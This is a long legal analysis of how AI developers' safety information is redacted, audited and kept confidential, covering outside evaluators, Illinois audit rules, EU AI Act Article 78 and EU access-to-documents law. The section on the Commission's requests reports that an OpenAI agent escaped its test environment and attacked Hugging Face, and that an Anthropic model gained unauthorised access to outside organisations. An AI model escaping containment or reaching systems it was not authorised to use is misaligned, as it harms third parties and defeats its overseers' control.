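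The existing laws also give the state some power over redactions. A large developer can be fined for failing to publish a "compliant" document, and a framework with unnecessary redactions arguably does not comply. The Attorney General could demand the unredacted original in a lawsuit over that failure. But officials who cannot see the redacted text will rarely know they have a reason to sue.

The best reply is that others can examine the secrets even if the public can't. Anthropic argues in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors and some, "like compute or training information", is commercially sensitive. It instead gives outside evaluators deep access and has them publish their evidence and conclusions. The public could learn more this way than from a framework with fewer redactions,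 provided the evaluators are free to publish what they find.

### Who decides what evaluators publish

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that outside evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI promised "editorial independence" days later. On 13 October, Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reported, citing two people familiar with the negotiations, that both companies had nonetheless sought significant control over publication.

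The companies feared that evaluators working in their offices would take secrets to competitors. They discussed having their own staff watch the evaluators and barring evaluators from working inside two companies at once. These measures address a real risk without affecting what the public learns, so they are easier to justify than control over the published findings. Another person told Reuters that the information companies most want to protect can overlap with the information needed to judge a model's risk, which leads to arguments and redactions.

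Stan (2026) reports in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted strict control until at least 5 October, but that by 8 October Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed. Anthropic said that evaluators it had worked with before choose their own methods and decide what to publish, but that it keeps a right to review and approve reports by new firms while they learn how its models work. OpenAI said that it did not want to approve whole reports. It usually removes secret details, and evaluators may say when it has made large cuts.

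Two days after the Reuters report, Anthropic announced that it was giving staff of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, access similar to that of its own employees. Anthropic kept the authority to require redactions of certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

METR's assessment of 5 November came from such an arrangement. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR spent more than eleven weeks at the company, held about 15 interviews and studied internal data, including figures on training compute. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. It also disclosed that Anthropic had redacted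 most of the evidence METR found most informative, so the public could not check much of the reasoning behind the estimate.

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's August report. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it put its central estimate just below two and said this was more likely too high than too low, but that a factor above two was plausible. METR was able to correct the impression left by the public version. It calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. Readers of the public version alone could not have known how close the estimate was. This is equally good evidence for Anthropic's argument that access helps and for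 the view that a company should not have the last word on its own summary.

Anthropic also pays one of its evaluators, Accenture. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic said pooled or government funding would be better, and that no standards for such work existed yet.

### Illinois's audits from 2028

Illinois law will require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large developer, whichever is later. The company may pay the auditor, but the payment cannot depend on the results, and neither may have a financial interest in the other. The law calls for "generally accepted auditing standards", which the AI industry will have to develop quickly.

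The auditor can see everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including the unredacted framework. To protect its secrets, the company may require the auditor to read documents on its premises, forbid copying and restrict note-taking, so the most sensitive documents do not have to enter a government archive. The auditor reports whether the company has substantially complied with the law's rules on frameworks and transparency reports, and describes any material failure.

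The company, not the auditor, publishes the report. It has 30 days to put a summary and a redacted copy on its website and send the redacted copy to the state. Officials can ask for access to the report, but the law still allows the redactions. Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought control over publication in private contracts, and Illinois gives developers much of that control.

However, the audit could also provide some of the scrutiny Hattingh wanted. The auditor checks compliance with Section 10, which requires redactions to be necessary, so an auditor who compares the two versions of a framework can report that the company removed too much. Hattingh doubted that auditors chosen by the developer would have the interest or expertise to judge trade-secret claims. That concern is fair in borderline cases, but an auditor needs less expertise to notice that a company has blacked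 out an embarrassing test result. If the company also redacted the auditor's finding from the audit report, it would have to explain why publicly, as far as it could without revealing the secret, and the Attorney General would have grounds to demand the original.

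## Article 78 of the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act makes developers report a model's total training compute, its parameter count and a description of its training data, and Article 78 limits what officials may do with that information. None of the three American state laws makes developers report total training compute. The Act applies to any company that puts a general-purpose AI model on the European market, even if it has no office in Europe. A general-purpose AI model is one that can perform a wide range of tasks and that other companies can build into their products, such as the models behind ChatGPT and Claude. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises these models.

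The EU amended the Act in 2026 through a regulation known as the Digital Omnibus, which took effect on 27 July according to *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI*, a note by the Portuguese law firm Abreu Advogados. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the whole Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke, shows that the amendments changed several provisions around Article 78 but not the article itself.

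### What developers hand over

Article 53 requires a developer to write technical documentation for each general-purpose model and keep it up to date. Annex XI sets the minimum contents, which include the model's architecture and number of parameters, the compute and time used in training, and the energy consumed. The developer must also say where it got the training data, how it filtered the data and how many data points there were. For a model with "systemic risk", it must add its evaluation results and, where applicable, describe its red-team testing. The Act presumes systemic risk if training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in the American state laws.

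The documentation therefore contains all three quantities in C = 6ND, or close equivalents. Energy consumption is almost as revealing as compute, and Annex XI lets a company that does not know its energy consumption estimate it from its computing resources. If each chip performs 4 × 10^14 operations per second and draws 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the cooling, a run of 10^26 operations takes 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds and uses about 97 gigawatt-hours. The same calculation can be reversed to estimate compute from energy, so an official who redacted only the compute figure would hide very little.

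Developers hand over this documentation only if the AI Office or a national authority asks for it, so much of it may never enter a government archive. But a developer outside the EU must appoint a representative there, who keeps a copy available for ten years after the model goes on the market, and that copy could also be stolen.

The AI Office can also obtain information in other ways:

| Source | What the AI Office receives | When |
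|---|---|---|
| Incident reports (Article 55) | Relevant information about serious incidents and possible remedies, for models with systemic risk | "Without undue delay" |
| Code of Practice | Safety frameworks and reports on the risks of particular models | As the signatory adopts a framework or releases a model |
| Information request (Article 91) | Existing documentation and anything else needed to assess compliance | By the deadline in the request |
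| Evaluation (Article 92) | Access to the model through an interface or other technical means, "including source code" | By the deadline in the request |

The Code of Practice is voluntary, but a developer that does not sign it has to show the Commission in some other way that it complies with the Act. The last two sources are compulsory. A developer that ignores an information request or gives an incomplete answer risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

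Annex XI does not require developers to report a cluster's address or describe how they guard their weights. But Article 55 requires developers of models with systemic risk to protect the model and its physical infrastructure, and the AI Office can use Article 91 to ask how they do it. The Commission may appoint outside experts to evaluate a model under Article 92. That article does not mention weights, and a developer could reasonably insist that the experts test the model on the developer's own machines.

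### Whose secrets, and who must keep them

Article 78(1) binds the Commission, the national authorities that police AI products, the bodies that certify those products, and "any other natural or legal person involved in the application of this Regulation". The last group clearly includes an outside expert who tests a model for the AI Office, and probably also the developer's representative.

Article 78 applies even if the developer does not request confidentiality. It covers whatever officials obtain "in carrying out their tasks and activities", whether the developer volunteered it or answered a formal demand. Section 705(d) of the Defense Production Act does not cover documents volunteered outside that Act, but within its scope it protects even published figures if the company requests confidentiality. Article 78 requires officials to "respect the confidentiality" of information, so it does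 not protect information that is already public.

The paragraph lists the interests that secrecy should protect:

- trade secrets, source code, other intellectual property and confidential business information
- effective enforcement of the Act, including inspections and audits
- public and national security
- the conduct of criminal and administrative proceedings
- classified information

Only the first item mainly protects the company. The security item covers information that Exemption 4 leaves unprotected under *Seife*. The AI Office could protect the methods of a biological weapons test because publishing them would endanger the public, even if no competitor would want them.

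American judges usually justify secrecy on the grounds that it encourages companies to be candid. *Recital 167*, a page in the European Commission's online guide to the Act, instead gives the purpose as "trustful and constructive cooperation of competent authorities". That purpose suits a law under which authorities in 27 countries may hold copies of the same file.

Article 78 relies partly on other laws, because it requires officials to respect confidentiality "in accordance with Union or national law". For Commission staff, the main rule is Article 339 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which forbids them to reveal professional secrets, in particular information about businesses, even after they leave their jobs. Unlike the Defense Production Act, neither article has an expiry date.

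The confidentiality duty has applied since 2 August 2025, a year before the Commission could fine developers of general-purpose models. Article 113 of the Act lists Article 78 among the provisions that apply from that date, although the online copy of *Article 78* at artificialintelligenceact.eu gives the date as August 2026.

### What officials may ask for, and how long they may keep it

Under Article 78(2), authorities may request only data that are "strictly necessary" for assessing risks and exercising their powers. Article 91 requires only that additional information be "necessary", which is a looser test, so a developer that considers a request too broad would rely on Article 78. To assess whether a developer can prevent the theft of its weights, the AI Office plainly needs a description of the access controls, but it would have a much harder time explaining why it needs the proportions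 of different kinds of data in the training set.

Authorities must also take "adequate and effective cybersecurity measures". This goes further than Section 705(d), but the Act does not define "adequate" or name a technical standard. In practice, a developer may be able to test whether an authority's measures are adequate only after a break-in.

The same paragraph requires authorities to delete data as soon as they no longer need it for its original purpose. A similar duty would have forced BIS to justify keeping the answers to its January 2024 survey. But deletion must also comply with other EU or national laws, which may include rules on official archives. The AI Office can also reasonably keep its evidence for as long as a company might challenge a fine in court. It does not have to tell developers when it deletes their data.

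### Sharing information within Europe and abroad

Article 78(3) gives AI developers almost no protection. It requires authorities to consult others before disclosing certain information, but only where the information concerns high-risk AI systems used by police, border, immigration or asylum authorities and disclosure would endanger security. They must consult the authority that supplied the information and the deployer, meaning the police force or other body that uses the system, but need not consult the company that built the underlying model.

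The paragraph also requires police and immigration authorities that develop such systems themselves to keep the technical documentation on their own premises, where only inspectors with security clearance may read it. This arrangement would also be sensible for a developer's account of how it guards its weights, but the Act reserves it for public authorities.

Other articles allow documents to be shared well beyond the body that first received them. If a national authority investigating a high-risk recruitment tool cannot get the information it needs about the general-purpose model inside it, the authority can ask the AI Office under Article 75(3). The Office must supply whatever it considers relevant within 30 days. A national equality body may then obtain documents from that authority under Article 77. The Act's duties for such recruitment tools begin only in December 2027, so the AI Office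 has little reason to use this route yet.

Each recipient must follow Article 78, so the confidentiality rule still applies after a document is shared, whereas New York's exemption no longer applies once the state sends a report to BIS. The weakness of the European arrangement is the number of copies. Each national authority has its own computer systems and applies its own country's law on official secrets, and the developer might not know which authorities have its training compute figure.

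Article 78(5) allows the Commission and member states to exchange confidential information with regulators outside the EU when necessary. The two sides must first have a confidentiality arrangement that guarantees "an adequate level" of protection. The FTC, which is investigating the same two companies, could therefore receive the AI Office's files only under such an arrangement. The Act does not require anyone to warn the developer beforehand.

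Article 78 has no exception for lawmakers, whereas several American statutes expressly preserve access for Congress. The European Parliament can ask the Commission for confidential documents, but a 2010 agreement between the two institutions lets the Commission attach conditions, such as requiring that they be read in a secure room.

Whether officials may use the information for another purpose depends on which article they used to collect it. Since 2 August 2026, Article 75a has limited information that the AI Office collects under that article to "the purpose of this Regulation". Article 75a applies to AI systems, including those a developer builds on its own model. No equivalent sentence applies to information collected about the model under Article 91. If the AI Office asked OpenAI about ChatGPT under Article 75a, the limit would apply. If it asked about the model behind ChatGPT under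 Article 91, OpenAI would have to argue that the deletion rule implies a similar limit. A request under either article must state its legal basis, so the developer can tell which article applies.

### Lawful disclosure

The protection for trade secrets does not apply "in the cases referred to in Article 5" of the Trade Secrets Directive, a 2016 law that lets companies sue people who steal or leak their secrets. Article 5 lists defences to such claims. A court must dismiss the claim if the defendant was exercising freedom of expression, including press freedom, or revealing wrongdoing to protect the general public interest. The other defences cover employees who inform their workplace representatives and people protecting a legitimate interest that the law recognises.

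These defences fit journalists and employees better than regulators. On a narrow reading, Article 78 only ensures that a person with one of these defences does not violate the Act. On a broad reading, the AI Office itself could publish a training method whenever it identified a legitimate interest in doing so. The narrow reading is more convincing because a regulator can nearly always point to some public interest, so the broad reading would leave little of the duty of confidentiality. But the broad reading has some support, since the exception appears in a paragraph about the duties of authorities.

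If an AI Office evaluator discovered that a developer had concealed a failed safety test and gave the results to a newspaper, the exception might be a defence against an accusation of revealing trade secrets, but it would not remove the confidentiality protections for security or for a continuing investigation. The evaluator could also face discipline, because the EU's staff rules protect whistleblowers who report to their superiors, the EU's anti-fraud office and certain other official bodies, but generally not those who go straight to the press.

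Employees of the developer have somewhat more freedom. Article 87 applies the EU's whistleblower directive to violations of the AI Act. It protects people who report to an authority and, in some circumstances, people who go public, for example if the authority has failed to act in time or the public is in imminent danger.

Article 78(4) adds two more exceptions. Authorities may exchange information and issue warnings, so the AI Office could tell power companies that a new model had found a flaw in their software. The Act does not require the office to consult the developer first. People and authorities must also provide information where a member state's criminal law requires it. A prosecutor investigating a hack could demand a national authority's copy of an incident report. The Commission's copy would be harder to get because EU treaty law makes the Union's archives inviolable, so the prosecutor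 would need the Commission's cooperation.

The Act also requires the Commission to ensure publication of a list of general-purpose models with systemic risk, subject to the protection of trade secrets. It is therefore public in Europe that a company has such a model, whereas BIS never named the companies that answered its survey. When the AI Office fines a company over an AI system, it must publish the company's name, the main content of the decision and the penalty, with due regard for confidential information. Article 101, which covers fines for models, does not require publication and mentions only informing the board of member states' representatives. The Commission would probably publish a major fine anyway, since it routinely does so in competition cases.

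### What a company can do about a leak

Article 78 contains no penalty for an official who breaks it. Osborne Clarke's text of the Act includes fines of up to €1.5 million for EU institutions, but these apply to the AI systems the institutions use. A developer whose information is wrongly disclosed has to look to other laws for a remedy.

Commission staff who disclose information without permission can face discipline under the EU's staff rules, ranging from a written warning to dismissal, and former officials can lose part of their pension. The company whose information was disclosed cannot demand a particular punishment and receives no money from the disciplinary process. Officials of national authorities are subject to their own country's law. Germany, for example, can imprison a public official who reveals a business secret.

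Article 340 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union requires the EU to compensate for damage that its institutions or staff cause in performing their duties. The developer must sue in the EU's General Court within five years and prove that the Commission seriously breached a rule meant to protect the developer, that the developer suffered actual damage, and that the breach directly caused the damage.

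The leading case on wrongful disclosure is *Adams v Commission* (1985). Stanley Adams, a manager at the Swiss drug company Hoffmann-La Roche, told the Commission about his employer's anticompetitive practices in 1973 and asked it to keep his name secret. The Commission later gave the company documents that helped identify him, and did not warn him of the danger. The Swiss authorities arrested him when he next entered the country. The Court of Justice held the Commission liable but halved his compensation because he had also been careless. The ruling shows that the Commission may have to pay compensation for a disclosure even if it intended no harm. It also suggests that a developer should point out any harmless-looking detail in its documents that could reveal a secret, such as an energy figure.

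Article 340 gives a developer some advantages over an American company relying on the Takings Clause. *Monsanto* protects trade secrets as property, whereas Article 340 covers damage in general, so a claim could concern a compute figure that is confidential but not a trade secret. A developer could also argue that the Commission had failed in its cybersecurity duty, although one sophisticated break-in would not prove a serious breach. Causation may be the hardest part to prove, because if three national authorities and the developer's representative hold the same document, the developer may be unable to show where the thief got it. If the source was a national authority, the developer would have to sue that country in its own courts.

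The damage is also difficult to value. In 2010 the General Court awarded Systran, a translation software company, about €12 million because the Commission had let another contractor work on software containing Systran's know-how. The Court of Justice overturned the award in 2013, holding that the dispute arose from a contract and that the General Court had no jurisdiction over it. A developer that gives the AI Office access under a written agreement should therefore check which court the agreement names.

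As in the United States, stopping a disclosure is better than suing afterwards. Article 78 does not require advance warning, but the Court of Justice did in *AKZO Chemie v Commission* (1986), a competition case. The Commission had given a chemical company's documents to a rival that had complained about the company. The Court held that when a company claims its documents are business secrets, the Commission must hear the company before releasing them and, if it rejects the claim, give the company a chance to go to court first. EU judges can also suspend publication while they consider a case, as they did in 2013 for parts of a cartel decision against the glassmaker Pilkington. A developer could expect similar treatment from the AI Office, because the Court based its rule on the general protection of business secrets.

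### The Commission's requests to Anthropic and OpenAI

The first real test of these rules came after the security incidents of summer 2026, when an OpenAI agent escaped its test environment and attacked Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Yicai's *两家美国人工智能公司面临欧盟正式调查* (2026), a Chinese business news report, says both companies disclosed that the incidents happened during tests of their models' hacking abilities.

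The Commission gained the power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models on 2 August and sent its first information requests later that month. In an interview for Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, the EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, said that some developers of the "most advanced" models had received requests, but she did not name them. The Commission asked how developers prevent people or AI from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor the use of models after release. It separately asked more than 30 companies how they comply with copyright law.

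The names of the companies became public in October. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) summarises Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), which reported that the AI Office had questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about the summer's incidents. The office had decided that the documents the companies had volunteered were insufficient. The subjects Virkkunen listed in a speech in Dublin closely match those of the August requests, so she may have been describing those requests rather than new ones.

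On 4 December, Newpost's *Bloomberg* (2026), a Greek summary of a Bloomberg report, said that the Commission planned to open proceedings against both companies as early as that month. The protection would vary from stage to stage:

| Stage | What Article 78 should keep secret | What can become public |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary documents | How the agent escaped and which safeguards failed, unless the company has published this | Whatever the company announces itself |
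| Information requests | The companies' answers, including how they protect their weights | That the requests exist, and their general subjects |
| Formal proceedings | The technical evidence | The company's name and the suspected violation |
| Preliminary findings | Other companies' secrets and officials' internal papers | Possibly a summary |
| Final decision | Trade secrets and details that would help an attacker | The violation, the fine and the main reasons |

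Announcing an investigation may hurt a company's reputation or share price, but it does not reveal information that the company supplied in confidence. Article 78 also protects the effectiveness of investigations, so the Commission may keep an investigation confidential when publicity would damage it. A company cannot easily use this protection to claim a right to secrecy for itself.

Article 78 also doesn't stop the AI Office from using a developer's voluntary report as evidence for a fine. Euractiv reported that OpenAI notified the EU under the Act of the attack on Hugging Face. If OpenAI admitted in the notification that staff had ignored a warning, the AI Office could keep the admission from the public and still use it as evidence.

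Both companies may argue that the Act does not cover the incidents. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, though it does not exclude "testing in real world conditions". Lawyers disagree about whether the exclusion still applies to a test that reaches the public internet. If the companies win this argument, they could avoid a fine, but their documents should stay confidential. The AI Office obtained the documents while carrying out what it took to be its tasks, and Article 339 of the treaty protects professional secrets even if the AI Act does not apply. A company whose answers to BIS turned out to fall outside section 705 would have weaker protection.

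Before it fines a model developer, the Commission must send the company its preliminary findings and let it respond. To respond properly, the company needs to see the evidence, but the file may contain other companies' secrets. The file on OpenAI, for example, might include Hugging Face's account of its defences or Anthropic's answers to the questions OpenAI was asked. Article 101 leaves the detailed procedure for these cases to a separate Commission regulation.

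The Act's new rules for AI systems show one way to balance these interests. Under Article 75d, the accused company gets access through "negotiated disclosure", in which the parties agree on who may read which documents, and the AI Office decides if they cannot agree. The company may not see officials' internal papers or their correspondence with national authorities. In EU competition cases, the company's outside lawyers are often allowed to read a rival's confidential documents if they do not share them with their client. That would work for most of Hugging Face's account. But Article 75d also allows the AI Office to disclose whatever is "necessary to prove an infringement", so a third party cannot assume that a crucial document will stay hidden from the accused company.

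### Do trade secrets obstruct the regulator?

Critics worry that companies will use Article 78 to keep information from regulators. In *Secrecy Without Oversight*, a July 2025 post on an Oxford University law blog, Gauci argues that Article 78 favours companies. Regulators may seek only what is strictly necessary, while a company can claim a trade secret with little evidence. The Act has no special procedure for settling disputes over these claims, so he thinks a regulator may have to go to court before it can see the documents, which gives the company a way to delay.

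Article 78 restricts what officials do with information after they receive it, but it does not give a company the right to refuse to provide it. Article 53 makes this fairly clear. A developer must give some documentation to companies that build products on its model, but the Act expressly preserves trade secret protection in that case. The duty to give documentation to the AI Office has no such qualification. Article 53 also requires officials to treat what they obtain, "including trade secrets", in accordance with Article 78, which makes sense only if developers have to hand over their trade secrets.

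Gauci also writes that Article 78 says secrecy must not hinder enforcement. The article contains no such sentence, though it does list effective enforcement among the interests that officials must protect.

Gauci's best evidence is the Court of Justice's ruling in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), in which a credit-scoring company had cited trade secrets to avoid explaining an automated decision to the person it affected. The Court held that the company could not settle the question itself, and that a regulator or court must weigh the competing interests in each case. The ruling fits quite well with Article 78, although Gauci regards it as a correction of the article. A regulator must see a trade secret to weigh it, and Article 78 makes it safer for a company to disclose the secret to the regulator.

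Gauci's argument about delay is stronger. "Strictly necessary" is vague enough for a company to contest almost any demanding request, and a dispute of several months matters when models become obsolete within a year. But refusing is risky, because the Commission can fine the company first and leave it to challenge the fine in court. So far, the reported events do not show the obstruction that Gauci predicts. The AI Office found the voluntary documents from Anthropic and OpenAI inadequate and used its formal powers, and neither company is known to have refused to answer by citing trade secrets.

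The criticism applies better to information meant for the public. Developers must publish a summary of their training data, but according to Euractiv many have published only sketchy summaries or none. Article 78 does not excuse them, because it covers information that authorities obtain, not information that companies must publish.

Gauci proposes giving companies 30 days to justify their claims, which would directly address the delays. Gauci also proposes secure facilities where experts could examine sensitive material without publishing it. These would help developers as well as regulators, especially if the AI Office let its experts read an account of a company's defences there and kept no copy.

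## Requests for AI documents held by the European Commission

The public can ask the European Commission for documents that AI developers have sent it, even though Article 78 of the AI Act requires officials to keep such information confidential. This right comes from Regulation 1049/2001, the EU's counterpart to the US Freedom of Information Act. It covers documents the Commission holds, whether its own staff or a company wrote them. The AI Office is part of the Commission, so the Regulation applies to its files too.

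### Who may ask, and how long it takes

*Regulation (EC) No 1049/2001* (European Parliament and Council, 2001) gives a right of access to documents only to EU citizens and to people and organisations based in a member state, whereas anyone in the world can make a FOIA request. Rules that the European Commission (2024) adopted in December 2024 require applicants to give their name, country of residence and postal address. An American journalist in San Francisco would normally need a colleague in Europe to make the request.

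Applicants must also ask for documents rather than facts. The Commission can treat a question such as "How much compute did this model use?" as a general enquiry outside the Regulation, and it refuses requests that would require staff to compile a new document. A request for a named model's technical documentation would be valid if the AI Office has a copy. If its experts had read the documentation on the developer's premises without copying it, the Commission would have only their notes.

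| Step | Time limit |
|---|---|
| Commission answers the request | 15 working days, or 30 if it is complex or bulky |
| Applicant asks the Commission's Secretariat-General to review a refusal | 15 working days |
| Secretariat-General decides | 15 working days, or 30 in exceptional cases |
| Applicant sues in the General Court | About two months |
| Applicant complains to the European Ombudsman | Two years |

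If the Commission misses a deadline, the applicant can treat its silence as a refusal and go to the next step. The General Court can annul a refusal. The Ombudsman, who investigates poor administration by EU bodies, charges nothing but cannot overrule the Commission. A complaint to the Ombudsman does not extend the time limit for a lawsuit, so applicants who complain first will usually lose the chance to sue.

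### What the Commission must withhold

The Commission must refuse access if disclosure would undermine public security, defence, international relations or personal privacy, however strong the case for publication. Under Article 4(2) of the Regulation, it must also refuse access if disclosure would undermine commercial interests, court proceedings, legal advice, or the purpose of inspections, investigations or audits, unless there is an overriding public interest in disclosure. If an exception covers only part of a document, the Commission must release the rest.

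The Commission must explain how disclosure would damage a company before it can withhold a document under the commercial exception. American courts, by contrast, have asked since 2019 mainly whether the company keeps the information private. EU law protects companies better in another respect, because its exceptions are mandatory and a developer can base a lawsuit on the exception itself, while FOIA's exemptions are optional for the agency. The public security exception could also cover the methods of a biological weapons test.

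Applicants made 6,434 requests for documents in 2025, according to the European Commission's *Report from the Commission* (2026). The Commission released 28.5% of the documents in full and 48.7% in part, and withheld 22.8%. Many of the redactions probably removed little more than names, because personal data accounted for more than half of the exceptions applied to initial requests. Asking for a review is often worthwhile, since the Secretariat-General allowed more access to about two thirds of the documents it reconsidered. Investigation files are harder to obtain. The exception for inspections, investigations and audits accounted for 8% of the exceptions applied to initial requests but 21.5% of those applied on review.

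### The iBorderCtrl lie detector

The EU courts have applied these rules to an AI project. iBorderCtrl, which the EU funded through its Horizon 2020 research programme, tested a "video lie detector", software that analysed travellers' faces as they answered questions and estimated whether they were telling the truth. Patrick Breyer, a German digital rights activist who entered the European Parliament in 2019, requested documents on how officials had approved the project, whether the technology was ethical and lawful, and how well it had worked. The European Research Executive Agency, which managed the grant, withheld most of them to protect the project partners' commercial interests. Breyer sued in March 2019.

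The General Court of the European Union's *Sentenza del Tribunale (Decima Sezione)* (2021) was partly in the applicant's favour. It found that the agency had not fully dealt with his request for the approval papers, and had withheld entire documents although some passages contained nothing commercially sensitive. According to EU Reporter's *Transparency lawsuit against secret EU surveillance research* (2021), the agency could no longer keep the ethical and legal evaluations completely secret. It could still withhold passages about the specific iBorderCtrl system, including its particular risks.

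Breyer also argued that the public had an overriding interest in debating surveillance technology before governments adopted it. The court accepted that such a debate was in the public interest, but considered that the partners' duty to publicise their research results would largely satisfy that interest. The Court of Justice ruled on Breyer's appeal on 7 September 2023, according to *Breyer Case*, a note by the law firm De Bandt. Biometric Update's *EU court rules research can be trade secret* reported that he lost, and that the work was merely research. An applicant seeking test results for a model that millions of people already use could therefore argue that the public interest is stronger.

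Patrick Breyer announced in *Breyer’s lawsuit forces EU to publish secret AI surveillance research* that the first ruling in his lawsuit had still led to the release of many documents, some redacted, which he then published.

### A drug company's objection

In *PTC Therapeutics v European Medicines Agency*, a drug company tried to stop an EU agency from releasing a study report from its application for approval of Translarna, a treatment for Duchenne muscular dystrophy. Another drug company had requested the report, according to *CJEU, C-175/18 P*, a summary by the law firm Jacobacci. In November 2015 the agency decided to release the report with some redactions. PTC argued that the whole report was confidential, but lost in the General Court in 2018 and in the Court of Justice in January 2020.

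The Court of Justice of the European Union's press release *The Court confirms the right of access to documents* (2020) summarises the reasoning. A company that objects to disclosure must identify particular passages and explain how releasing them would foreseeably harm its commercial interests. A general warning that competitors might misuse the data is not enough. The company must also explain this before the agency decides, because the courts judge the decision on the information the agency had at the time. Witness statements that companies supplied afterwards therefore did not count.

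*Seife v. FDA*, the American case about a drug for the same disease, had the opposite outcome because the regulator had shown foreseeable harm. A developer submitting a document to the AI Office should therefore mark the sensitive passages and explain how a rival could use each one.

### The general presumption of confidentiality

The Commission normally has to read a requested document and assess its contents. For some kinds of file, however, the EU courts allow a general presumption of confidentiality. The Commission may then assume that disclosure would cause harm and refuse the request without examining each document. The applicant can argue that the presumption does not apply to a particular document or that an overriding public interest requires its release, but both arguments are difficult to make without having seen the document.

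The European Ombudsman's *Recommendation on the European Commission's refusal to give public access* gives examples of files that qualify, including those on state subsidies, mergers and fraud investigations. The laws governing these procedures give outsiders no right to see the file and require the Commission to keep it confidential. The courts reasoned that public access under Regulation 1049/2001 would undermine those restrictions.

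In the PTC case, the Court of Justice held that an institution may always examine a document individually instead of relying on the presumption. An AI developer therefore could not insist that the AI Office use the presumption to refuse a request.

### Would AI Act files qualify?

No court appears to have decided whether the presumption covers files under the AI Act. The Commission's December 2024 rules apply it to procedures under the Digital Markets Act and the Digital Services Act, "and comparable administrative procedures". The rules do not mention the AI Act, although it was already in force.

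The Commission would have a good argument that an investigation of an AI model is comparable. Article 78 requires confidentiality, the AI Office can demand information much as competition investigators can, and the AI Act gives the public no right to see the resulting file. However, the General Court has held that an institution cannot change its duties under Regulation 1049/2001 through its own rules. The Commission's list therefore does not settle the question, and two lawsuits are challenging the rules that contain it. Agence Europe's *NGO ClientEarth taking European Commission to EU Court of Justice* (2025) reported that ClientEarth, an environmental organisation, brought one of them in September 2025.

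Privacy International's *How New EU Access to Documents Rules Can Reduce Transparency* notes that no court had accepted a presumption for either technology law when the Commission wrote its list. It also cites internal guidance in which the Commission describes refusing access to other kinds of files without assessing them individually, even though the courts had "not (yet)" approved a presumption for them. The Commission will very likely take the same approach to AI investigations until a court stops it.

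The General Court of the European Union could have clarified the matter in its *Judgment of the General Court (First Chamber)* (2026) but did not. Edward Batchelor, a lawyer for TikTok's owner, ByteDance, had requested internal Commission papers about the decision to apply the Digital Markets Act to ByteDance. The Commission refused, relying partly on a general presumption. The court upheld the refusal on a different ground, the need to protect ByteDance's pending lawsuit against the decision, and did not rule on the presumption.

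A dispute about the social media platform X is more helpful to applicants. In September 2023 a journalist requested the risk assessment that X had filed with the Commission under the Digital Services Act. The Commission refused, opened an investigation into X, and then relied on the presumption when it reviewed the request. X published a redacted version in November 2024. The European Ombudsman's *Decision on the European Commission’s refusal to give public access* (2026) confirmed that using the presumption was maladministration, because the law requires platforms to publish these reports and X could not expect the whole document to stay secret. The Commission still refused to assess the redacted passages, and the Ombudsman could not force it to.

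The Ombudsman's main argument would not help someone requesting a developer's technical documentation, because the AI Act does not require its publication. The argument is stronger for safety frameworks and model reports, since the EU's Code of Practice calls for public summaries of them in some circumstances. The Commission also argued in the X case that it could not judge which passages were commercially sensitive. The Ombudsman replied that this is part of the Commission's job, and that would be equally true for AI documents.

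A court would probably accept the presumption for the file of a formal AI Act investigation. The case for it is much weaker for documents that the AI Office collects in routine supervision, because there may be no procedure that disclosure could disrupt.

### A request for the technical documentation

A researcher in Vienna might ask the AI Office for a developer's Annex XI documentation, which includes the model's training compute, parameter count and data sources. The result would depend heavily on when the researcher applied.

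Before an investigation, the AI Office should assess the document individually and consult the developer unless it is obvious whether to release it. The Office could withhold the unpublished compute figure and the description of the training data because competitors would benefit from them. The rest, such as the model's release date, licence and intended tasks, would mostly be public already, so the researcher might receive a partial release that reveals almost nothing new.

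**During an investigation**, the Commission would probably invoke the presumption and refuse the entire request, and it would not have to release even the harmless pages. The researcher could still argue for an overriding public interest, but would need a specific one. In *Batchelor*, the General Court rejected general appeals to transparency and noted that openness carries less weight for administrative files than for legislation. A better argument would be that particular red-team results show a danger that the model's users still face. In its decision on X, the Ombudsman treated scrutiny of serious risks as a public interest, but a court might want more evidence that the documents would help people protect themselves.

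The need to protect an investigation gradually disappears after it ends. Under the 2024 rules, proceedings count as "on-going" until nobody can challenge the final decision in court. If the Commission fined the developer in December 2027 and the developer appealed through both EU courts, the matter might remain open into the 2030s. The entry on the technology laws "and comparable administrative procedures" could still apply after that, because it is not limited to ongoing cases. The Commission could cite the Court of Justice's 2012 ruling in *Agrofert*, which allowed the presumption for a merger review that had already ended.

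Commercial interests can also justify secrecy long after a case has closed. But EU courts generally treat business information more than five years old as no longer secret unless the company shows that it still matters commercially. The company would find this difficult to show for the amount of compute used to train a long-retired model, and easier for a data-filtering method still in use. The researcher could apply again once circumstances had changed, though the public security exception might still protect a description of how the company secures its model weights.

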